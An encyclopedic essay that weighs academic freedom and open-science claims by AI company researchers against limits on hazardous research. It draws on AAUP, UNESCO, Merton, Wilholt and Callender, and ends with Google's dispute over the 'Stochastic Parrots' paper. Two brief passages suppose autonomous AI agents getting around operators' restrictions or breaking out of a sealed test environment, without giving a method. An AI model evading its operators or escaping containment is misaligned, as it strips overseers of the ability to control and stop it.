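# Academic freedom claims for hazardous AI research inside companies

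## What academic freedom and open science are

Academic freedom protects scholars from control by employers, funders and the state when they choose, pursue and publish research, teach, or speak in public. Open science is the practice of making papers, data, code and methods available so that others can check and reuse them. The two overlap, since a scholar who may not publish has little to share, but open science places demands on scholars rather than protecting them.

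Companies now build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for profit and largely under confidentiality agreements. Some of this work could do serious harm. When governments propose limits on it, some company researchers and sympathetic academics object that the limits would violate academic freedom or close off open science. They are borrowing ideals that have a long history and fairly specific terms. They often also appeal to freedom of research, the wider claim that anyone who does science, in a university or elsewhere, should be free to investigate and publish. Philosophers have their own grounds for that claim. Academic freedom in the stricter American sense came out of disputes between professors and the people who ran their universities.

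### The professors' texts of 1915 and 1940

German professors were protected as civil servants, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Academic Freedom and Tenure*, American professors had to rely on associations, above all the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). In 1915 the AAUP set up a committee of fifteen under the Columbia economist Edwin Seligman. Within the year he received eleven complaints, which involved dismissed professors, professors who had resigned in groups, and a dismissed university president.

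The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* divided academic freedom into freedom of inquiry and research, freedom of teaching within the university, and freedom of "extramural utterance and action", meaning what a professor says and does outside the university. Most of it covers teaching and public speech. The committee set research aside because it considered infringements there rare, though it called "complete and unlimited freedom to pursue inquiry and publish its results" the first condition of progress in every field. The part on public speech was new, and Wilson (2016), in *AAUP's 1915 Declaration of Principles*, calls it a radical advance.

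The committee argued that citizens and legislators depend on experts, and that experts are useful to them only if their conclusions are their own. University trustees therefore hold their power in trust for the public, and a professor is their appointee but not, in the proper sense, their employee. The committee compared professors with federal judges, whom a president appoints but may not instruct. Its case for academic freedom also rested partly on professors' independence from money. A professor should be "exempt from any pecuniary motive or inducement" to reach a conclusion that study alone would not support, and the committee thought that even the appearance of such a motive corrupts the profession.

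The committee's remarks on "proprietary institutions" bear most directly on companies. Such an institution might be a college that a church founds to spread its faith, or a school that a manufacturer funds to teach the advantages of a protective tariff, a tax on imports that shields home producers. The trustees may hold the staff to the founder's purpose because nobody has promised free inquiry. The committee declined to say whether these institutions ought to exist, but it said that they must not "sail under false colors" and that a university that restricts its professors' intellectual freedom forfeits its claim to general support. The committee was thinking of doctrines and wrote nothing about industrial laboratories, so applying the passage to an AI company takes a short inference. By this standard, a company does nothing wrong when it directs its scientists towards its own ends, as long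 as it does not present their output as the work of independent scholars.

The freedom also carried duties. Only people who worked "in the temper of the scientific inquirer" could claim it, which meant competent and patient inquiry, a fair account of rival opinions and, outside the classroom, no hasty or exaggerated statements. Fellow scholars were to judge whether someone had fallen short, because trustees lacked the competence and might have other motives. The committee warned that if the profession let its freedom shelter incompetence or uncritical partisanship, outsiders would police it. It claimed absolute freedom of thought and inquiry for the profession as a whole, but expressly not absolute freedom of utterance for each member.

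Twenty-five years later the AAUP and the Association of American Colleges agreed on a shorter text, the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which a wide range of educational organisations has since endorsed. Here research comes first. Teachers have "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided that they perform their other academic duties adequately. When they speak as citizens they should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they do not speak for their institution. Tenure, a permanent post after a probationary period, gives them the security to use these freedoms. A note extends the word "teacher" to the investigator who has no teaching duties but "is attached to an academic institution". So a pure researcher qualifies, while a scientist whom only a company employs falls outside the text. (The US Supreme Court called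 academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" in 1967; how much that is worth in court is a separate matter.)

The second half of the sentence on research is quoted less often. Under it, research "for pecuniary return", meaning for money, should rest on an understanding with the university's authorities. The drafters did not ban or define paid research, and they left the content of the understanding to each university, but professors were no longer to decide on such work alone. The tone is more relaxed than in 1915. The drafters seem to have assumed that some professors would take outside money, and to have asked mainly that the university know and agree.

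### Neighbouring freedoms

Suppose someone has written a paper about a dangerous flaw in a chatbot. If the author is a professor and her dean orders her not to publish it, she has a complaint about academic freedom. If the author is a hobbyist and the state prosecutes him for posting it, his complaint is about free speech, which belongs to everyone regardless of competence and carries no duty to satisfy fellow experts. If a legislature orders the university to close the laboratory, it interferes with the university's autonomy, which is its power to run its own affairs. A university can also use its autonomy to violate academic freedom, as when trustees dismiss a professor whose work is inconvenient, and disputes of that sort gave the 1915 committee its work. If a regulator forbids the firm to sell the chatbot, the firm may have a good case, but the case concerns commercial liberty, the freedom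 to decide what to make, what to sell and what to keep to itself.

A company scientist whose manager blocks her paper has no tenure and no committee of fellow scholars to hear her case, and the manager is exercising the firm's commercial liberty against her. If academic freedom ought to extend beyond the university, she has the best claim to it, but it does not follow that her employer has one. A rule that stops the firm from releasing a model limits the firm, and it limits her as a researcher only to the extent that the firm would have let her publish.

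### Merton's norms and the UNESCO Recommendation

The belief that science should be open predates the phrase "open science". The American sociologist Robert Merton gave it a classic statement in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), when totalitarian governments were attacking the independence of scientists. He described four norms that scientists consider binding on one another. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks and later writers often call communalism, means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer gets only recognition for them. Disinterestedness means that science as an institution keeps private motives from determining the results. Organized skepticism means suspending judgement and testing beliefs against evidence and logic. Merton inferred these norms from what scientists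 approve of and what makes them indignant, not from how often they comply, so examples of secretive or self-serving scientists do not refute him.

Company research strains two of Merton's norms, communism (the common ownership of knowledge) and disinterestedness. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of common ownership. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Later generations admired Cavendish's talent but faintly disapproved of his silence. Merton also held that common ownership of knowledge is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cited an 1897 American court decision under which an inventor may withhold what he knows from the public.

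Merton's account of disinterestedness is less familiar and probably more useful here. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare in science because scientists know that other experts can check their results. This control weakens when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who cannot check the results, and people can then use the authority of science to serve their own interests. Legislators are in roughly this position when a company scientist describes a system that no outsider has examined.

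The nearest thing to an official definition of open science is the Recommendation on Open Science (UNESCO, 2021). The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021 with the agreement of 193 countries. It aims to make scientific knowledge "openly available, accessible and reusable for everyone", including publications, data, software, source code and hardware designs. Under it, scientists should also open the research process to people outside the profession. Its guidance to governments is not binding.

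Under open science, access should be "as open as possible", but restrictions are allowed if they are proportionate and justified. UNESCO accepts restrictions on grounds that include human rights, national security, privacy, confidentiality and intellectual property. Where full openness is impossible, holders of data or code may share them with specific users under set criteria. This is called managed access when sensitive data, methods or models are given only to applicants who have passed a check. UNESCO's passage on open hardware makes the free circulation of code, tool descriptions and equipment subject to national law on safe use. UNESCO adds that greater openness brings greater responsibility, including the responsibility to watch for conflicts of interest and the social consequences of research.

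UNESCO wants governments to ensure that publicly funded research is open, but says only that the principles "should also guide" privately funded research. That wording is weaker, and confidentiality and intellectual property are accepted grounds for restricting openness, so a firm has plenty of room to keep its work to itself. National security is also an accepted ground. Someone who cites the Recommendation against a security restriction therefore has to show that the restriction is disproportionate, which requires an argument about the particular risk.

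### Science under managers

The British physicist John Ziman contrasted Merton's norms with the way companies do research. In his book *Real Science* (2000), which the blog post *Post-Academic Science* (2009) quotes at length, he described industrial science as proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert (PLACE). He joked that a good industrial scientist gets PLACE, while an academic gets CUDOS, the initials of Merton's norms after Ziman added originality to them.

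| Industrial science | What Ziman meant | Academic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The firm owns the knowledge and need not publish it | Findings belong to the community |
| Local | Work on particular technical problems | Work towards general understanding |
| Authoritarian | Managers direct the researchers | Researchers act as individuals |
| Commissioned | A practical goal comes with the job | The pursuit of knowledge |
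| Expert | The firm values people who solve problems | Colleagues value personal creativity |

Only the first row directly conflicts with one of Merton's four norms. Nothing in the list stops a firm from being universalist or skeptical internally, and it has good reason to find out whether its results are true. But it need not let outsiders find out. Ziman saw the consequence in the hybrid, market-driven science that he thought was replacing academic science. He said its practitioners usually tell "nothing but the truth" on matters they know about, but employers and clients often prevent them from telling "the whole truth".

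Ziman called his own contrast very schematic, and there are other reasons to treat it cautiously. Aberdein, in a 2003 review of *Real Science*, observed that the book rests on Ziman's long experience as a scientist and administrator rather than on case studies. He also reported Ziman's view that universities now run as much on PLACE as on CUDOS. Sauermann and Stephan, in *Conflicting Logics* (2013), used survey data on more than 5,000 life and physical scientists and concluded that the usual picture of two opposed cultures overstates the differences. Their sample did not consist of AI researchers, so it cannot settle how an AI company behaves today, but it does suggest that the employer's name is weak evidence of which norms govern a piece of research. Who chose the question and who could have stopped the paper are usually better evidence.

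### Hazardous AI research and the companies that do it

Much AI research endangers nobody, but some counts as hazardous because its results can also help attackers. A model that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder break in. A model that is good at biology may speed up vaccine work, but it may also give someone the expertise they lack to make a biological weapon. Another worry is that systems that act on their own for long periods with access to real computers may get around their operators' restrictions, and in the worst case the operators may be unable to stop them. Releasing a model makes these risks more serious because, unlike a paper that its author can correct, a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.

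Companies now do most of this work at the frontier, meaning work on the most capable models in existence at a given time. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, industry produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. As of February 2026, the data included 87 models from companies, one from academia, and a handful from collaborations and other sources. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons that range from state-of-the-art results to historical significance, so the figure doesn't cover every AI model and isn't limited to frontier models. Industry's share of frontier models may well be higher, since companies also run the largest training computations.

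According to the same chapter, 80 of 95 notable models were released without their training code, and only 4 had fully open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI points out that this makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results or test safety claims.

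Openness in AI is often partial. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained numerical parameters, whether or not its data and code are also released. People can then run and modify the model, but UNESCO says replication generally requires open code, open data and a specification of the computing environment.

Company researchers are commonly subject to several restrictions on what they can say. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract that forbids a person to reveal information an organisation treats as confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the organisation, even with facts that are already public. Prepublication review is an employer's or funder's check of a paper before publication. Depending on who checks the paper and what they may remove, the review can be a search for trade secrets or a way to block unfavourable findings.

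Dual affiliation means holding a university post and a company post or stake at the same time. A professor with both has academic freedom in the university role but may have signed it away in the company one, and an audience will not always know in which role the professor is speaking. This confusion matters most when the subject is regulation, because of the risk of regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the firms they ought to govern. A professor with shares in an AI company may sincerely oppose a safety rule, but a legislator cannot easily tell whether the objection is sincere. The 1915 committee was concerned with even the appearance of a financial motive because of listeners in the legislator's position.

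## Arguments over extending research freedom to company scientists

The AAUP tied academic freedom to a university post, so company scientists who want a similar freedom need an argument that applies wherever they work. In *Scientific freedom*, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2010) observed that debates about science often appeal to the freedom of research but rarely argue for it, and he reconstructed two arguments. The epistemological argument is that science is a collective effort to find things out, and researchers organise this effort efficiently only if they are free. The political argument is that citizens need scientific knowledge to form sensible political preferences, so someone must produce it independently of the major political powers.

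### Wilholt's grounds and the company researcher

In a shorter German essay, Wilholt (2012) also considers a more basic argument from personal autonomy. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought that free investigation of any object was a human right, because nobody can act freely without knowledge. Wilholt doubts that this argument supports much today. At most, it implies that we shouldn't hinder individuals who seek knowledge by their own efforts, whereas modern science is a joint enterprise that the public pays for. He notes that public roads also add to everyone's freedom of movement, but nobody demands a freedom to build them. Companies fund their own research, so his point about public funding doesn't apply to them, but research at a firm with a data centre is still a joint enterprise rather than one person's own effort.

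The epistemological argument is that nobody can tell in advance which approach to a problem will turn out well, so a community does best to let researchers try many, including unorthodox ones. A company scientist who is told to make an AI model better at finding flaws in software, but is free to decide how, already has most of the freedom this argument can justify. Wilholt thinks the argument is most convincing for the choice of method and much less so for the choice of question. He points to the many innovations from industrial laboratories as a sign that moderate restrictions on topic do little damage. Very narrow assignments do more damage, because a new approach often changes the question slightly.

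One argument for research freedom is that it helps the collective search for knowledge by spreading researchers over many approaches. This works only if researchers learn what worked and what failed elsewhere, and a company that keeps its failures secret leaves its rivals to repeat them. A company's ownership of its scientists' results therefore weakens the argument more than its control of their agenda, which doesn't matter much here. Wilholt adds that freedom of research can never be worth more to a political community than the knowledge it yields. A community has less reason to grant the freedom if it gets only the products and never sees the knowledge.

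The political argument goes back at least to 1792, when the mathematician Condorcet advised revolutionary France that no public authority should have the power to stop new truths that went against its policies. Wilholt bases his version on democracy, arguing that a government that can steer the knowledge voters rely on can undermine the process that makes it legitimate. He extends the protection to cover steering or suppression by similarly powerful actors. He doesn't name AI companies, but a large one could reasonably count as such an actor when it alone knows how its systems behave.

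The political argument gives a company scientist a strong claim against her employer. If she finds that the company's model does something alarming and her manager suppresses the finding, citizens lose the kind of knowledge that the argument is meant to protect. The argument also helps the company, though less. A government that forbade research into the failures of its own AI systems would violate the principle whether it forbade professors or company staff. But the argument gives a company little help against a rule that requires laboratories to guard dangerous models against theft, because such a rule doesn't push anyone towards a particular finding.

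### What firms pay for

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) modeled why anyone should do research in universities if companies can buy and own ideas at every stage. Their explanation is that scientists like to decide what they work on, whereas the usual one is that companies underinvest in ideas they can't fully profit from. In their model, a university commits to letting scientists choose their work, while a firm can't make that commitment and has to pay them to give up the choice.

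The model has six quantities:

- *k* is the number of stages between a first idea and a finished product, and every stage has to succeed.
- *V* is the value of the finished product.
- *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist takes the "practical" approach, which is the one that moves the project forward. The alternative approach never moves it forward.
- *α* is the chance that the scientist, once she has seen the problem, prefers the practical approach anyway.
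- *R* is the wage she could earn in some other job.
- *z* is what it costs her, in money terms, to work in the way she likes less.

A university pays her *R* and lets her do as she likes, so the stage succeeds with probability *αp*. In a firm the manager always orders the practical approach, so the stage succeeds with probability *p*. The scientist foresees that the order will go against her wishes with probability 1 − *α*, and she asks for *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. Write *W* for the value of succeeding at the current stage. At the last stage *W* is simply *V*, and at earlier stages it is the expected value of the project from the next stage on. The expected payoffs are then:

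- firm: *pW* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*
- university: *αpW* − *R*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − *α*)(*pW* − *z*). As long as there is some chance that the scientist would rather do something else, the firm does better exactly when the expected gain from success, *pW*, is greater than her dislike of taking orders, *z*. Since *W* grows as the project approaches a product, the project does better in a university at first and in a firm later, and there is never a reason to move it back.

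In a made-up example, a project has three stages with one scientist at each, and *V* = 100, *p* = ½, *α* = ½, *z* = 10 and *R* = 1. The firm has to pay a wage of 6 and the university a wage of 1. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, with the better payoff at each stage becoming *W* for the stage before it.

| Stage | *W* | *pW* | Firm's payoff | University's payoff | Better setting |
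|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 100 | 50 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 25 − 1 = 24 | Firm |
| 2 | 44 | 22 | 22 − 6 = 16 | 11 − 1 = 10 | Firm |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | University |

At stage 1, *pW* is 8, which is less than the 10 that it costs the scientist to be overruled, so the university wins.

Aghion and colleagues also worked through an example with eight stages and as many scientists at each stage as are worth paying. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities, and the project succeeds with probability 7.8 percent. If firms take over as soon as doing so is profitable, after the first stage, the probability falls to 4.4 percent, because firms pay more for each scientist and so hire fewer. The wage gap has some empirical support. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Stern (2004) of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found that jobs that left room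 for the scientist's own research or encouraged publication paid roughly 20 to 30 percent less.

If a company scientist's salary includes a premium for doing as she is told, she seems to have been paid to give up the freedom she now claims. I think that is right as far as her own preferences go.

A company scientist's pay premium compensates her for doing work she would rather not do, but it doesn't compensate the public for findings it never sees. On Wilholt's political argument, citizens have an interest in knowing what she found, and she can't sell that interest on their behalf.

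Some firms give their scientists a degree of freedom. 3M and Google, for example, apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In one model of this practice, a manager must make an effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. More effort makes her more likely to succeed, and at the most profitable level of effort her chance of learning enough is (1 − *α*)*pW*/*θ*, where *θ* measures the cost of effort. As the product gets closer, *W* rises and the manager takes control more often. A company laboratory can therefore feel like a university for years until its work becomes valuable, so anyone who judged it by its early years would overestimate its independence.

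The model's payoffs include the product's value and the scientists' wages but not harm to third parties, so anyone who applies it to hazardous AI research has to add that harm. Suppose that the finished product in the three-stage example does an expected 60 of harm to people who neither made it nor bought it. Its net value is then 40, and the same calculation gives 14 for the last stage, 2.5 for the middle one and −0.375 for the first, so nobody should start the project. A firm that bears none of the harm still expects a payoff of 44 at the last stage and carries on. Direction by managers also makes the harmful product more likely to be finished: all three stages succeed with probability 1/8 in a firm and 1/64 in a university. But universities aren't necessarily safer, because academics in the model publish freely, and a dangerous method would then reach everybody.

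### The case for extension

The strongest textual support for extending research freedom to company scientists is UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which the organisation's General Conference adopted in November 2017. It applies to all scientific researchers, whatever the legal status of their employer, the type of organisation they work in or the motive behind the research, so it covers scientists at AI companies as well as professors. It says researchers should work in a spirit of intellectual freedom, be protected from undue influence on their judgement, and be able "to contribute to the definition of the aims and objectives" of their programmes and to the choice of methods. The preamble connects the phrase "academic freedom" with open communication of results, which it calls the strongest guarantee that those results are accurate.

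Governments also have a treaty commitment, under Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The article does not mention universities. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, discussed this freedom in its *General comment No. 25* (2020). The comment mainly concerns a different right in the same article, everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and it begins by observing that science brings both benefits and risks, which are unequally distributed. Mancisidor, a member of the committee, calls the document authoritative guidance in *A Very Short Introduction to General Comment No. 25*. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that it is not binding.

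The legal scholar Klaus Beiter (2019), in *Where Have All the Scientific and Academic Freedoms Gone?*, reads Article 15 as a common basis for the rights of all scientists, inside and outside higher education. Governments must respect everyone's right to science and prevent others from infringing it. Beiter thinks the duty to prevent infringement matters especially when private industry does the research. Companies usually invoke freedom of research to oppose government interference, but if that freedom is part of the right to science, as Beiter holds, a company scientist can invoke it to seek government protection from a manager who suppresses her results.

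Another argument for protecting company scientists is that good science doesn't depend on who pays for it. The philosopher Craig Callender, in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, concedes that science thrives in companies and in autocratic countries, neither of which offers academic freedom in the usual sense. He also cites reviews that found industry-funded studies are generally free of fabricated data and similar misconduct. If a company chemist and a professor run the same experiment with the same care, it seems arbitrary to protect only the professor.

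Governments, like companies, can suppress inconvenient research, and private money can keep it going. In Callender's account, Congress withheld federal funds from research on gun control and gun injuries for more than two decades, and the work survived on private funding from bodies such as the Joyce Foundation and RAND. Those funders weren't gun manufacturers, so the comparison with an AI company that studies its own products is limited.

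### Replies to the case

Beiter himself would extend to company scientists only some of the freedom that academics have. He thinks every scientist has "ordinary" freedom of science, while academic freedom is a stronger version for people who teach or do research in higher education. They need more protection because society gives universities the task of seeking the truth on everyone's behalf, and scholars who do this sincerely attract hostility. Because companies pursue profit, he accepts that they may set the research agenda and assign roles. Company scientists can't ordinarily enforce their freedom directly against their employer, although he thinks labour law should take that freedom into account. His refusal to extend full academic freedom to companies is more telling because he is critical of regulation and wrote the article to warn that governments were destroying science by over-managing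 it.

Beiter does, however, let companies as well as their research staff rely on ordinary freedom of science. This conflicts with the view that the freedom belongs to researchers alone. But he bases the freedom on the discovery of truth and says that scientists must exercise it mainly in the interest of society. It is hard to see how an owner who suppresses a finding could claim it on that basis.

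The UNESCO text gives company scientists limited support. It doesn't have the status of law, according to IYBSSD 2022, the website of a United Nations year for basic science, and its recommendations are addressed to governments. The right it describes, to "contribute" to a programme's aims, is weaker than a right to set them. UNESCO also defines science partly by how scientists validate it, "through sharing of findings and data and through peer review", so a laboratory that shares nothing doesn't fully meet the definition. Its staff would probably still count as researchers, because the text also covers experimental development, the work of turning results into something usable.

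Callender responds to the point about who pays by arguing that good individual studies can add up to a misleading whole. The tobacco industry's research council funded work on other possible causes of disease, such as carpet fumes, radon and genetic dispositions. Some of this work may have been sound, but it still drew attention away from smoking. The reviews that found little misconduct in industry-funded studies also found that their results favour the industry more often than those of other studies. Peer reviewers can't catch this, because they see one paper at a time and never see the studies that nobody funded or published. The chemist and the professor may deserve equal protection for the same experiment, but the funder influences which experiments are done and which results are published. On the political ground, this objection is serious because citizens need the whole body of evidence.

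Callender mainly discusses whether universities may refuse money from certain industries. In 2007 a council of the University of California's faculty senate voted 43 to 4 against a ban on tobacco funding, citing academic freedom. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher, had argued that academic freedom required the university to refuse the money. Callender notes that the council's position was awkward because professors had developed academic freedom a century earlier partly to resist corporate influence.

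Callender draws on a story from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a monarch who has no time for research hires a counsellor to do it for him. The monarch would be irrational to tamper with the counsellor's reports, since he is paying for an honest opinion. Callender argues that it would be equally irrational to let somebody fund the counsellor in order to deceive the monarch. He concludes that a university may refuse money from a funder that systematically deceives the public, and that academic freedom is no objection, because its purpose is to produce independent knowledge. Opponents reply that if only one industry would pay for a line of research, a ban on its money ends the research. Callender takes this objection seriously, and he claims only that such bans are permissible, not that universities should always impose them.

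The story also applies to the company scientist. The firm that employs her is in the monarch's position and would be foolish to distort the reports it reads itself, but it has no similar reason to let anyone else read them. When she testifies to a legislature about AI risk, the legislators need an honest counsellor, but the firm pays her.

Callender accepts that science has never been free of political and social influence, citing Brown and Guston's *Science, Democracy, and the Right to Research* (2009). If so, a right to research is a political claim addressed to fellow citizens, who may reasonably ask what they get in return. It can't rest on the idea that science is apolitical. Wilholt similarly says that an appeal to scientific freedom should begin a public debate and never end one.

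### Asking, publishing, using and deploying

Callender counts four freedoms within "freedom of research": choosing a topic, choosing a method, drawing one's own conclusions and deciding whether to publish. For hazardous AI research, it is more useful to separate the freedom to ask a question, to use dangerous means of answering it, to publish the answer, and to deploy the results.

Suppose a researcher wonders whether an AI agent could break out of a sealed test environment. She can read and reason about the question without endangering anyone. If she publishes a working method, she helps both the people who build such environments and the people who want to defeat them. If she runs a capable agent with real tools to find out, she may harm outsiders even if she publishes nothing. And if her employer sells the agent, customers will run it in settings she doesn't know about.

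A company scientist's claim to academic freedom is strongest for asking questions, though even there it isn't absolute. Philosophers have long argued about whether some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are a standard example. Her claim to publish depends heavily on the content, since citizens need to know that an AI agent can escape, but few of them need instructions for making it do so. Her claim to use dangerous methods is weak. Freie Universität Berlin, in an article on the freedom of science, describes a consensus that moral considerations may limit the means of inquiry, because the discovery of truth doesn't justify every method.

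Deployment is mostly a matter of commercial liberty. Research on members of the public normally needs their consent and an ethics review, so a company that argues deployment is a kind of research, because it learns from its customers, is asking for more oversight. Posting a model's weights online blurs the line between publication and deployment because it does both at once, so a company that does this needs an argument for each.

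A company that wants no outside check on dangerous experiments is asking for more freedom than professors have. Universities routinely accept limits on how research is done, and Callender lists many of them. Outrage over medical experiments without consent, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, led American universities to set up boards that review experiments on people, and universities also check how researchers treat animals. Conflict-of-interest offices examine cases such as a professor who owns shares in the company that funds her work. Some universities ban classified research because nobody outside can read, review or teach it. In 2019 Berkeley, MIT, Oxford and others suspended new funding from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, largely on security grounds. Professors have fought some of these rules, and in 2006 an AAUP report criticised how ethics boards treated research on human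 subjects. But Callender knows of no serious commentator who thinks the freedom to do research is absolute. UNESCO's 2017 text likewise recommends independent ethics committees and methods that are "humanely, scientifically, socially and ecologically responsible".

Limits on means can still go too far. According to Callender, Wilholt uses "freedom of means" for the resources that research requires, and in that sense means and questions are hard to separate. Opponents of funding bans say that research takes laboratories, machines and staff, so a researcher who can't get money for a topic can't pursue it. Similarly, a strict cap on the size of training runs would make some questions impossible to answer, even though studying them would be legal. A government that imposes such a cap should be able to say which danger justifies the loss.

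### Five conditions for a legitimate claim

People who want to extend research freedom to companies say that the protection should follow the work, wherever it happens. Their opponents mostly reply that company work lacks the features that justify the protection. Both sides could therefore look at a particular case and check whether the features are there. Five seem to matter:

1. The researchers choose the question, or at least have a real say in it.
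2. They may publish results that their employer dislikes.
3. They let outsiders check those results.
4. They disclose their interests.
5. The freedom they claim is their own and not the owner's.

This list combines the arguments of the authors above. None of them proposes it, and some would object to parts of it.

The condition that scientists choose their own questions comes from Aghion and colleagues, who treat scientists' control over their projects as the defining feature of academia, and from the UNESCO right to contribute to a programme's aims. It has to be a matter of degree, since Wilholt is probably right that moderate restrictions do little harm. Control of equipment also matters, because a manager can settle a scientist's choice of method by buying apparatus that suits only one approach, as Aghion and colleagues observe. An AI company can do the same by deciding who gets computing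 time.

The freedom to publish unwelcome results follows from Wilholt's political argument. It is probably the most revealing of the five, because any company will publish results that make it look good. A company can grant this freedom without publishing everything. For example, it can withhold the details of an attack for safety reasons but let its scientists announce that the attack works.

UNESCO's definition of science includes outside checking, and Merton used such checking to explain why fraud in science is rare. Managed access for qualified outsiders would be enough, without opening the research to everyone, provided that the company doesn't pick only friendly ones.

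UNESCO's 2017 text asks governments to ensure that researchers who advise on policy disclose conflicts of interest, and universities already require something similar of their staff. Disclosure doesn't correct the selective funding that Callender describes, but it gives the audience a reason to look for it. The text applies to part-time researchers only while they are doing research, so a professor who also lobbies for a company does not have a researcher's protection while lobbying.

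The condition that the freedom must be the researchers' own rests on Wilholt's observation that only individual researchers and research groups can supply the variety that the epistemological argument requires. He concludes that the argument can't justify the independence of science as a whole from outside interference. If so, it can hardly justify a corporation's independence. Beiter would disagree, since he allows companies to invoke ordinary freedom of science. One practical test of whether a claim meets the condition is whether the scientists could publish or investigate anything against their employer's wishes if the government withdrew the disputed rule.

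Society still has to weigh a claim that meets all five conditions against the harm the research might do. A company that meets none of them may still have a good objection to a badly written law, on grounds of cost, commercial liberty or free speech. Professors can also fail to meet the conditions. A tenured professor who does classified work for a government, on a question the government chose, has very little of the freedom that tenure is supposed to protect.

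## Google's review of its researchers' papers

In December 2020 more than a thousand Google employees demanded that the company respect academic freedom. Google had just parted ways with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. The paper surveyed the drawbacks of this technology, which Google had begun to build into its search engine. It contained nothing that an attacker could use.

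### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, and they decided to write about it together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google colleagues, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021).

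In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. They relied on earlier studies and ran no experiments. They cited an estimate that training a single model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the communities climate change hits hardest are also the least likely to benefit from the models. They also warned that developers take training text from the web in quantities that nobody can properly document, and that this text overrepresents dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, which a model may amplify. In their view, the models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, so fluent output can mislead readers who assume it has meaning behind it. They recommended that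 developers weigh the costs first, collect only as much data as they can document, and explore research that doesn't depend on ever larger models.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues within about a week. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to her but not to send it. By Gebru's account, based on notes she made at the time, the unnamed reviewers complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

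Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave more scholarly grounds in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints his email and one of Gebru's in full. Dean wrote that the paper was shared a day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and that it was approved and submitted before the reviewers had responded. The reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she started it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and in two months had heard nothing from those teams except requests for updates. Both accounts could be true, since telling colleagues about a paper early isn't the same as formally submitting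 it for review.

Dean's reasons may explain why Google wanted changes to the paper, but not why it insisted on withdrawal. Missing citations are a fair criticism, but authors normally respond by adding them. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, quotes a claim that Google's reviewers usually look for sensitive disclosures and never judge the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

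### Two departures and a petition

The following Tuesday Gebru told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had prepared her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, her team's laboratory. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. Kacholia replied the next night that Google couldn't agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". Kacholia added that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

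Google says that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says that Google fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation, and Google cut off her email account before she returned. She had offered to leave at a later date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google rejected the conditions, chose the date itself and complained of her conduct, which is closer to dismissing her than to accepting a resignation.

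The dispute was also about more than the paper, so treating it purely as a test of academic freedom simplifies it. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship, and she and Mitchell had complained for years about how Google treated women. Some colleagues found Gebru too confrontational, while others suspected a turf war with teams closer to Google's products. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

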